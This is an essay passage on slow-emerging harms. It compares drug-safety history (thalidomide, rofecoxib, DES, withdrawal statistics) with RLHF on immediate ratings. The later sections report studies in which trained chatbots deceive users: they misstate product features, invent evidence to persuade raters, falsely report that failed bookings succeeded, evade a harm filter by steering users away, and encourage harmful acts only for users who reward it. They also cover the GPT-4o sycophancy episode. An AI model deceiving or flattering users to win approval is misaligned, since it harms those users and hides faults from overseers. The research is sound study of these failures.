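The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sedative in November 1957, and doctors later prescribed it for morning sickness too. It damaged the embryo if a woman took it between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, estimates that more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects. Many had hands or feet attached almost directly to the body, a condition called phocomelia.

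Anyone could see thalidomide's harm at birth, about eight months after the mother took the drug, and such harm was extremely rare without it. A Munich gynaecologist who saw a case in 1959 found nothing like it in the records of a Bavarian institution for disabled children going back to 1913, according to *The History of Thalidomide*. Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, later showed a court that cases had risen as the drug's sales rose, with a delay of eight months (Time's *Drugs: Thalidomide on Trial*).

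German doctors nevertheless took four years to find the cause. Lenz asked one affected family which drugs the mother had taken, and they listed ten without mentioning thalidomide. Some products that contained the drug did not list it. By August 1961, another paediatrician had found thalidomide mentioned in five of his 20 cases, but he dismissed the connection because someone had wrongly told him that Americans used it widely and had no such births. When Lenz shared his own suspicions that November, the other paediatrician checked again and found 34 cases in which the mother had taken it.

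In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride made the connection faster. On 4 May 1961 he delivered a baby with phocomelia, the first he had seen at a hospital with 4,000 births a year. By 8 June, two more babies had been born with similar defects. Thalidomide was the only drug that the three mothers had taken, and on 13 June McBride persuaded the hospital to stop using it. *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities*, his letter to The Lancet that December, reported multiple severe defects in almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with a rate of about 1.5 per cent for any congenital defect among all babies. By then the drug's sellers had withdrawn it in Germany and Britain, and the epidemic soon ended.

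Thalidomide also damaged nerves in the hands and feet. This took longer to develop than the birth defects, often a year or more of regular use, but doctors traced it to the drug first. A German neurologist raised it with Grünenthal in October 1959. The company replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice", although doctors and pharmacists had been reporting some of the symptoms to it since April. Patients with nerve damage felt the tingling themselves, knew what they were taking and improved when they stopped, whereas the birth defects appeared in a child months after the mother had taken a tablet she might have forgotten. The nerve damage also helped protect American children, because it made Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing thalidomide for the FDA, suspicious enough to delay its approval.

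### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the rate of an illness that many of its users would have had anyway. Canada approved the drug on 25 October 1999 and issued a serious safety warning in April 2002, but it was still the country's tenth most prescribed drug in 2003. Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004, almost five years after Canada approved it. These dates come from *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014).

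The decisive evidence came from a trial with a different purpose, to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported its results for the heart and blood vessels in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 2,586 patients took either rofecoxib or a placebo, and after three years 3.6 per cent of those on the drug had suffered a blood clot, mostly in the heart or brain, compared with 2.0 per cent of those on the placebo. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 46 people on the drug and 26 on the placebo.

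A doctor with 100 such patients on rofecoxib would have seen about four suffer a clot over three years, compared with about two if none had taken the drug. Each case would have had a familiar explanation, such as age, smoking or high blood pressure. Even by examining the four patients carefully, the doctor could not have told which of them would have stayed well without the drug. Only a comparison between large groups could reveal the added risk.

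The difference in clots became apparent in the last 18 months of the trial. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the trial's final analysis, was compatible with either a delayed harm or a risk that rose early. So few people had clots in the first months that the researchers could hardly have told a real difference from chance. A harm can therefore look delayed because the evidence builds up slowly. Rofecoxib's harm was neither very rare nor clearly delayed, yet it went unrecognised while millions of people took the drug.

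### Diethylstilbestrol

From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, because they believed it prevented miscarriage. Some of their daughters later developed a rare cancer of the vagina. Vandenbroucke (2003) recounts in the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide: an unanticipated adverse effect* that one young patient's mother suggested the connection, remembering a drug she had taken during pregnancy two decades earlier. In 1971, three Boston doctors published a comparison of eight young women who had the cancer with 32 who did not. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, but none of the other 32 mothers had.

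A trial that followed the mothers until they gave birth could not have found this harm, however many women took part. Doctors recognised it after 20 years because the cancer was almost unknown in women so young and because a mother remembered taking the drug. If DES had instead caused a few extra cases of a common cancer at age 60, doctors would have had neither clue.

The delay also made the harm harder to stop. New cases of phocomelia ended within months of thalidomide's withdrawal, but after doctors stopped giving DES to pregnant women, the daughters of those who had already taken it remained at risk.

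### From launch to withdrawal

These cases are famous partly because they were so severe. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) studied a wider range of cases in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. They searched regulators' records, reference books and medical journals for products that companies or regulators withdrew because of harmful reactions, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. For each product, they recorded the years of its launch, the first published report of the reaction and its first withdrawal in any country.

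| Median interval | All 462 products | Products launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The first two medians don't add up to the third, because the typical product differs from row to row. The middle half of the products launched after 1960 left the market between 3 and 19 years after launch. For 31 per cent, at least five years passed before anyone published a report.

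Reports came sooner for more recent products, which Onakpoya and colleagues attribute largely to better monitoring. Some of the improvement may be an illusion, for the same reason that recent kernel bugs look short-lived. A drug launched in 2005 could enter this study only if it was withdrawn within about nine years, while one launched in 1965 could be withdrawn almost half a century later and still be included.

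Products whose harms doctors reported early took about as long to be withdrawn after the first report as other products did, and this delay did not consistently shorten among products launched after 1960. The record since 1985 is better, with over 80 per cent of withdrawals coming within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole study.

Part of the delay comes from uncertainty about whether the drug caused the harm. In 71 per cent of cases, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports, which describe individual patients and have no comparison group. Regulators also disagreed, withdrawing 39 per cent of the products in only one country and 9 per cent worldwide, so patients in many countries could keep taking a drug long after its first withdrawal elsewhere.

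Most drugs with a newly discovered harm stay on sale. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety, FDA safety communications, and new or stronger boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on an American label. Over about 12 years, 71 of the drugs (32 per cent) had at least one such event, and the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals.

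In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) studied 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, which lets a drug on to the market on early signs of benefit while trials continue. They found that 36 of the drugs (69.2 per cent) later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This figure is not directly comparable with Downing's 32 per cent, because they also counted ordinary warnings added to the label, which 33 of the drugs received. By Downing's narrower definition, at most 12 of the 52 (23 per cent) had an event, though the researchers had followed some of them for less than five years.

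Studies that cover longer periods find longer delays. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier study which estimated that a new drug had a 20 per cent chance of receiving a new boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings took more than seven years to appear.

### Which kinds of harm take longest

Few studies compare delays by type of harm, but Lexchin lists the dates for every drug that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 and that later left the market. Nineteen of the 528 approved drugs did so because of a specific safety problem:

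| Harm | Drugs | Approval to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of the bone marrow | 1 | 0.6 years |
| Skin reactions | 1 | 2.3 years |
| Liver damage | 6 | median 2.9 years (0.9 to 9.6) |
| Brain infection | 1 | 3.3 years |
| Muscle breakdown | 1 | 3.5 years |
| Heart and blood vessel problems | 7 | median 5.0 years (1.2 to 16.2) |
| Disturbed blood sugar | 1 | 5.5 years |
| Cancer | 1 | 21.2 years |

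The order is roughly as we would expect. Bone marrow failure is rare and dramatic, so a single case makes a doctor look for a cause. Heart disease and cancer are common, and cancer is also slow to develop. But most rows contain one drug, and the ranges for liver and heart problems overlap almost completely. The dates also depend on how many people took each drug and how willing the regulator was to act. One of the drugs that damaged the liver was never sold in Canada, so its date is that of the American withdrawal.

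In *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, Fan, Chan and colleagues (2022) examined 214 drugs for rare diseases. They found that those for long-term use had 2.76 times the rate of safety-related label changes in their first five years, possibly because harm builds up with the dose. They also point out that patients with fast-moving diseases may die before a drug's harms appear, which would make drugs for those diseases look safer than they are.

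### How voluntary reports filter harms

After approval, regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected reactions, but many never do. Onakpoya and colleagues list several reasons, including lack of time, forgetfulness, conflicts of interest, ignorance of the reporting system and doubt about whether the drug was responsible.

People report a harm less often when they doubt that the medicine caused it, so reports can mislead a regulator about which harms are most common. If people reported every kind of harm equally rarely, the regulator would learn of each one later but could still tell which were most common. Suppose a drug causes 100 severe skin reactions and 1,000 extra heart attacks. Doctors suspect the drug in half of the skin cases but in only 1 in 200 of the heart attacks, and they report a tenth of their suspicions. The regulator will receive about five reports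 of skin reactions and probably one or none of heart attacks, although the drug caused ten times as many heart attacks.

Duijnhoven and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting can detect rare reactions but not common illnesses that take a long time to develop. Systems such as the FDA's Sentinel therefore search health records for harms that no doctor has suspected.

Once someone has named a harm, other doctors start to recognise it. After a neurologist described three cases of nerve damage from thalidomide at a congress in April 1960, many colleagues reported their own, and by the end of May 1961 at least 1,300 cases were known. Publicity helps less when the illness is common. A warning that a drug may cause heart attacks will prompt doctors to report many that it did not cause, and nobody can tell from the reports alone which ones it did.

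Receiving more reports doesn't guarantee that regulators will find a greater number of dangerous drugs. Reports of suspected drug reactions in Canada rose from 4,663 in 1998 to 41,923 in 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. Yet about 4 per cent of the new drugs approved in each five-year period eventually left the market. Lexchin suggests that monitoring may have improved while the review before approval became less strict, but could not test this without the regulator's internal documents.

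### Harms that no record contains

All these studies cover only harms that somebody has found. The median of four years to the first report is for withdrawn products, and the median for all harmful products could be much longer. A sleeping pill that slightly raised the risk of dementia 30 years later would probably appear in these records as a drug without a safety problem.

The records are therefore good evidence that slow harms persist for years. They also make it plausible that most undiscovered harms appear late or are small increases in common illnesses, since quick and striking harms are the most likely to have been reported. But nobody can count the undiscovered harms, so the records can't show what share of them are of these kinds.

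More harms may remain to be found. The FDA had required 13 of the cancer drugs with accelerated approval to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies, and 12 of those (92 per cent) later had a safety action, compared with 62 per cent of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active searching may help to find harms. But the FDA may have asked for these analyses where it already expected trouble, which would also produce this difference.

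### Warnings and withdrawals in place of repairs

A drug company usually can't remove one harmful effect from a molecule the way a programmer can change a faulty line and leave the rest of the program alone. It can instead add a warning, tell certain patients not to take the drug, or withdraw it.

A warning works only if people follow it. Doctors now use thalidomide successfully against complications of leprosy and the cancer multiple myeloma, with strict precautions against pregnancy. But in Brazil, some leprosy patients have shared their tablets with people who didn't know the danger, and Vargesson reports that children have again been born with the same defects.

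Withdrawing a drug because it damages the liver also protects future patients from any slow harm it causes that nobody has discovered, whereas a repaired program keeps all its other faults. But patients lose the drug's benefits, which is often hard to see, and many will switch to another drug with undiscovered harms of its own. Evidence about a drug can also keep accumulating for decades, because the molecule stays the same. The link between DES and cancer still applied to the drug on sale 20 years later, by which time a software company might have replaced a faulty version many times.

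The choices doctors and companies make between drugs can also favour slower harms. Grünenthal promoted thalidomide as a sedative that people could not use to kill themselves, unlike the barbiturates of the time. Doses above 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight did not kill mice, while 300 milligrams per kilogram of the barbiturate phenobarbitone killed half of them. The mice had probably absorbed little of the thalidomide, since a finely ground preparation later proved highly toxic to them. Thalidomide seemed to avoid overdose deaths, which are immediate and easy to trace, but it caused a harm that took four years to recognise.

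Rofecoxib comes closer to active selection. Merck developed it to relieve pain with less of the stomach bleeding that older anti-inflammatory drugs cause. Doctors knew this harm well and could readily connect it to a painkiller. Rofecoxib spares the stomach because it mainly blocks one enzyme, COX-2, and several trials have linked this selective blocking to heart attacks and strokes. Selective blocking therefore seems to have reduced a visible harm while increasing one that doctors could hardly see. Two well-known cases can't show how often this happens, and many newer drugs are safer than the ones they replaced.

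## What immediate ratings teach language models

In RLHF, people usually rate an answer within minutes of reading it. A reward model trained on those ratings then scores a huge number of new answers, and no later step checks what happened to the people who followed the advice.

### How a pleasing answer spreads

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job and open a café. The chatbot could praise the plan and suggest names for the café, or it could point out that the user would have to sell 300 cups of coffee a day just to pay the rent. That evening, the praise adds 3 points to the user's welfare and the warning adds 2. A year later, a user who acted on the praise has lost their savings, which lowers their welfare by 20 points, while a user who heeded the warning has lost nothing. Over the year, the warning is better by 19 points, but a rating from that evening reflects only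 the 3 and the 2.

RLHF can turn this small early advantage into a strong habit. Reward models commonly assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

e^(*r*(A)) / (e^(*r*(A)) + e^(*r*(B))),

where *r* is the reward for each answer. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the praise (A) to the warning (B), the odds are 60 to 40, so e^(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) is 1.5. Training then raises the average reward, but with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. The best trade-off multiplies the odds of praise by

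e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/β) = 1.5^(1/β).

If β is 0.1, this is about 58. A model that praised such plans 5 per cent of the time before training, and otherwise gave the warning, would praise them 75 per cent of the time afterwards. If the raters instead saw the café's accounts a year later, and 60 per cent of them preferred the warning, the same training would cut the praise from 5 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

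Training has made the harmful answer 15 times as common, so this is active selection. The size of the later loss doesn't affect it, and the praise would become just as common if following it made the user lose 200 points instead of 20.

Praise becomes more common in a model's answers because it pleases raters, and the delay only keeps its drawbacks from lowering the rating. If two answers please raters equally, the ratings don't favour the one whose drawbacks appear later. A drawback that raters notice at once, such as the annoyance of a wrong refusal, lowers the rating and makes the answer rarer. Immediate ratings therefore favour answers that combine an early benefit with a late drawback, much as natural selection can favour a gene that strengthens growing bones and later hardens the arteries.

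Raters can also miss a failure because they don't look for it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking distinguishes an answer that is well sourced from one that merely looks it, and that preference collection skips this laborious step. A rater could expose an invented reference in a minute or two, but if raters never check, a fake reference earns the same reward as a real one.

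### Advice on televisions, restaurants and courses

*RLHS*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, tests the effect of immediate ratings on chatbots that give advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer asks about three products, such as televisions. Each has a price and eight features, and the catalogue lists each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot can see the whole catalogue, but the customer has to ask. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and may also want the lowest price. The other two tasks work the same way.

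The chatbots ran on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models whose weights Meta has published. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two different shops, chose what to buy and rated which shop gave better service. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each task, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and kept another 1,200 examples for testing.

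The researchers scored the true utility of each purchase from the catalogue. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose product lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Someone who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77. The customers also rated the service from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

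As training went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. This happened with both of the training methods in the table. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the chatbot to score well on a reward model, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts it on the comparisons themselves. These are the final results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task:

| Training method | When the simulated customers gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
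|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After seeing a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After seeing a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable product scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71 per cent of customers bought something that lacked the one feature they needed. Yet they gave the chatbot almost perfect ratings. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern in the restaurant and course tasks.

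In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two of the three televisions on offer had it, at $1,438 and $1,860. The catalogue did not specify the resolution of the third, which cost $1,010. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that the third had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The conversation seemed excellent to the customer until the television arrived.

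#### Rating the outcome instead of the promise

To repair this, the researchers delayed the rating until after a simulated outcome. The customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, and a language model then simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution. The customer then rates the service. In the conversation above, the chatbot trained this way recommended the $1,438 television.

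The simulated outcome comes from the catalogue and the customer's decision, so a false promise can't change it, even if it raises what the customer expects from a product. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. Even when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, though less accurately, PPO training produced a true utility of 0.12.

*RLHS* also gives a formula for how much a longer feedback window can help. Suppose that an effect one month from now counts γ times as much as the same effect today, where γ is less than 1. After *N* months of hindsight, everything still to come can change the comparison between two chatbots by at most

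γ^(*N*+1)(*r*₁ − *r*₀)/(1 − γ),

where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the best and worst possible results in a single month. Ordinary RLHF corresponds to *N* = 0. If γ is 0.9, a year of hindsight cuts the largest possible error by 72 per cent. If γ is 0.99, so that the user cares almost as much about next year as about today, it cuts the error by only 11 per cent. A window of fixed length therefore gives the weakest guarantee to people who care most about the distant future.

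#### The test with people

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who each went through one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used the version trained on immediate ratings and half used the one trained with simulated outcomes. Participants chose questions from a menu, read answers the chatbot had generated in advance, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the service again and could return the product.

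Straight after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the one trained on simulated outcomes. A company that looked only at these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot, although it was better. Once people knew the outcome, the rating fell to 2.65 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and was 3.71 for the one trained on simulated outcomes. True utility was −0.16 for the former and 0.43 for the latter, and regret rates, based on returns, were 64 and 23 per cent.

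The study used real people at the end, but a language model supplied all the ratings in training. To check that model, the researchers asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. With only ten scenarios, however, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 74 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The chatbots were also far smaller than current commercial ones, and the outcomes were unusually easy to simulate. Whether a television has 8K resolution can be checked in a catalogue, but the effect of a chatbot's advice on someone's marriage is much harder to simulate.

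A fix based on hindsight can also leave a smaller version of the fault. In a failure case from *RLHS*, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model and would have found that its racks did adjust, but nothing in the simulated outcome revealed the cheaper one. *RLHS* acknowledges that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices.

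### When raters have only a few minutes

Customers in the shopping task could not see the facts, but raters who can see them can still miss a fault if they have too little time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments. Most people would need around 15 minutes to read the passage. The researchers also gave ten students ten minutes to decide whether a computer program was correct, and let them run it on their own examples.

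After RLHF, raters approved more of the answers even though the answers were hardly more accurate. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programming task. With one of the reading task's reward models, raters accepted 65.1 per cent of wrong answers, up from 41.0 per cent before RLHF. Some answers supported a wrong choice with invented evidence from the passage.

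In a pilot study for the programming task, people tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program. The researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Training on this reward produced programs that passed the raters' tests but were partly wrong, and that people found harder to read.

This became one of the best-known experiments on the subject, but part of it has not held up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages off after a few hundred tokens. For 86 to 88 per cent of the questions, the remaining text contained too little information to determine the answer. The reward model did not receive the passage, so training could improve almost nothing except how persuasive the arguments were.

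They reran one of the two versions of the reading task with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, but had stayed at about 50 per cent in the original experiment. When they cut the passages short again, accuracy hardly improved, but it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human raters or rerun the programming task, in which the code had cut off about a third of the problems.

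Wen and colleagues replied, in the LessWrong version of the critique, that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long source. Some raters do work that way. But the corrected experiment suggests that RLHF favours persuasion over accuracy mainly when the model or its raters lack the information they need. When both have it, correct answers can be the easiest way to earn a high rating.

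### Training on approval from users

Unlike paid raters, who judge answers to other people's questions, users rate answers about their own lives, and a chatbot can adapt to what each of them has said. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what could happen if developers trained a model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The experiments mainly trained Llama-3-8B, repeating a cycle of conversations with simulated users, ratings and model updates.

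In one setting, users asked a chatbot to book a flight or another ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training on these ratings, the chatbot often said that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller might discover the failed booking at the airport, long after giving a thumbs-up.

The researchers then tried to fix this by having a second language model review the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users who cancel the trip don't get to the airport and find that they have no ticket, so they don't complain about it.

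This result is close to a direct demonstration of active selection. The filter removed the version of the fault that the reviewing model could detect, while the ratings still rewarded any behaviour that hid the error. The new behaviour was harder for both the reviewer and the user to notice. Filtering did reduce harmful behaviour in some of the other settings, so a repair can have this effect but does not always.

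In another setting, users asked a chatbot for emotional support while they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. The researchers made only 2 per cent of the users likely to reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and to give sensible advice to almost everyone else. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with those users (0.98^50). Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

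Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the repair had worked.

The simulation could exaggerate how easily this happens. The researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward harmful answers, and no real people took part. They got similar results with several Gemma-2 models, but even the largest, with 27 billion parameters, is small by current standards. The experiment is strongest as evidence of what happens once some users reward harmful answers, and it doesn't measure how many real users do so.

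Evidence from real users supports the same conclusion, but less directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Users gave favourable ratings to conversations with "disempowerment potential", which roughly means that the conversations could weaken a user's own judgment or control. However, the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. They may have liked the conversations for other reasons.

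### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A widely used model can become flattering when a company adds users' clicks to its training, as happened with OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in the year since its launch, each combining many smaller changes. The April update was meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data, and each of its changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

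OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together probably caused the trouble by weakening its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It believed users' clicks probably made the shift towards flattery larger because they can favour agreeable answers, but it did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

The update then generally did well on OpenAI's tests with prepared questions. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of others, the users who tried it seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

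The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, adds that one version won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that this version was too flattering. Return visits cover a longer period than a click on a single answer, but people can also return to a model that flatters them. Measuring over a longer period helps only if the measure gets worse when the model has the fault.

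OpenAI released the new version on 24 and 25 April. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day, it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Fixing the failure on discovery worked quickly once the update was in wide use. OpenAI said at the time that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Many of them could compare the new version with the one they had used a few days earlier, and flattery was easy to see in the text and to share. But the update had done well in the ratings, the A/B test and the tests on prepared questions despite the fault.

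#### What would have exposed a milder version

Suppose an update raised the share of answers that endorse a bad plan from 2 to 3 per cent. Few users would notice, because most would never receive such an answer and the rest would have nothing to compare it with. An A/B test might even show a small rise in approval. If each later update added another percentage point, no single update would produce an obvious change.

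Such an increase would still be easy to detect if somebody measured it directly. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, about 3,800 answers from each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 3 per cent. A company with 500 million weekly users could collect these in minutes. It could also test for flattery before release by asking the same question as users with opposite opinions and checking whether the answer shifts to match each opinion. After the episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process.

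Counting answers would not show how the extra endorsements affected people. To find out whether some users quit a job or ended a relationship as a result, someone would have to compare users of the two versions months later. OpenAI also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when it collects feedback. That might catch advice people come to regret, but not advice whose harm they never trace to the chatbot.

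Some of the most serious harms linked to flattery develop over many conversations. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to support users' long-term well-being, describes reports of people whose grip on reality weakened while a chatbot kept affirming their interpretation of events. Relatives who read the conversations afterwards said that ordinary supportive language had become part of the evidence for the delusion. Each answer might have looked kind to a rater who saw only that answer. These reports show that such cases occur, but not how common the cases are or how many of the people would have become ill anyway.

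### Effects that build over weeks

Several research groups have randomly assigned people to different chatbots and followed them for up to a month. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal calculations to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship.

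At the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had tired of the warmth and partly because they had come to like the colder versions more. They never rated the warmer versions as clearly more helpful. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

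A four-week window would still have favoured the warmer versions, though by a smaller margin. If both trends had continued linearly, the difference would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, but the study ended before then.

Attachment developed differently from enjoyment. Warmer versions raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 points and their wish for future AI companionship by a similar amount. This sadness grew over the month in every group, slightly faster with the warmer versions. Overall, 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. An estimated one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warmer version instead of a colder one.

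Another 1,506 people had a single conversation with a chatbot and answered questions a month later. The chatbot's warmth had no clear effect on how much they wanted AI companionship. A test with only one conversation would therefore have found the immediate appeal of the warmer versions but missed their later effect on people's desire for AI companionship.

The month of warmth had no measurable effect on emotional health or on social health, which covered loneliness and social contact. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. This seems more a missed benefit than a harm, because emotional health improved among those who discussed politics, while those who discussed personal matters stayed about the same as people who had only one conversation. That last comparison is weaker because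 the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many.

#### Agreeable advice and real relationships

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested agreement instead of warmth. The study divided 1,364 American adults into four groups. One group had a chatbot that supported whatever the user thought, one had a neutral chatbot, one had a chatbot that challenged the user, and one had no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

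People consistently felt better after talking to the agreeable chatbot. They found it more helpful and understanding than the other chatbots, and were more inclined to act on its advice. But over the three weeks, they were less satisfied with their contact with other people than users of the neutral chatbot were (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became almost as willing to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

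The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not a main test. They found no clear effect on how much time people spent with others, how understood they felt by others or how willing they were to admit they might be wrong. The evidence supports a slight change in how people felt about their relationships, but there is no sign that they withdrew from them.

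In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots without knowing which was which. When asked which one they wanted to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the agreeable one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. Nobody trained a model on these choices, but if a developer did, the calculation for the café suggests that agreement would become more common and that training would not penalise it for the later fall in satisfaction.

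#### Heavy use, lost skills and long conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of 981 people who used ChatGPT every day. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial loneliness and sociability.

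However, the participants decided how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of the other way round. On average, people became slightly less lonely over the month and spent less time with others. Since everyone used a chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, caused either change.

These three trials ended within a month, but under the guideline for long-term medicines, companies should follow some patients for a year. Many people have used chatbots for years. A dependence that takes a year to become harmful would not appear in any of these trials, although their results give researchers some idea of what to look for.

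People may not notice that they are losing a skill as long as the tool keeps working. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that after doctors at four Polish centres began using an AI detection system, they found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they did without AI than before. The system analysed images and was not a chatbot, and other changes at the centres could have contributed. Ratings of the tool could not have revealed such a loss, because the loss showed only when the doctors worked without the tool.

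A fault can also depend on the length of a conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. If a safeguard works for the first 100 messages and then begins to fail, a million one-message tests would all pass. Like a slow harm, this fault has a minimum delay, but the delay is measured in messages instead of months, so a developer can reach that point in an afternoon by simulating long conversations.

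## When fixing visible failures also removes hidden ones

Repairing one fault can remove others that nobody has noticed. Suppose a hospital's software shows the wrong dose for a child, and a programmer finds that one routine confuses pounds with kilograms. If she corrects only the number on that child's screen, the routine will keep causing errors everywhere else it is used. Correcting the routine itself also fixes the annual safety report, which relies on it and which nobody would have checked until spring. The number of slow faults a team leaves behind therefore depends partly on whether its repairs address the underlying cause.

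### Wentworth's case against iteration

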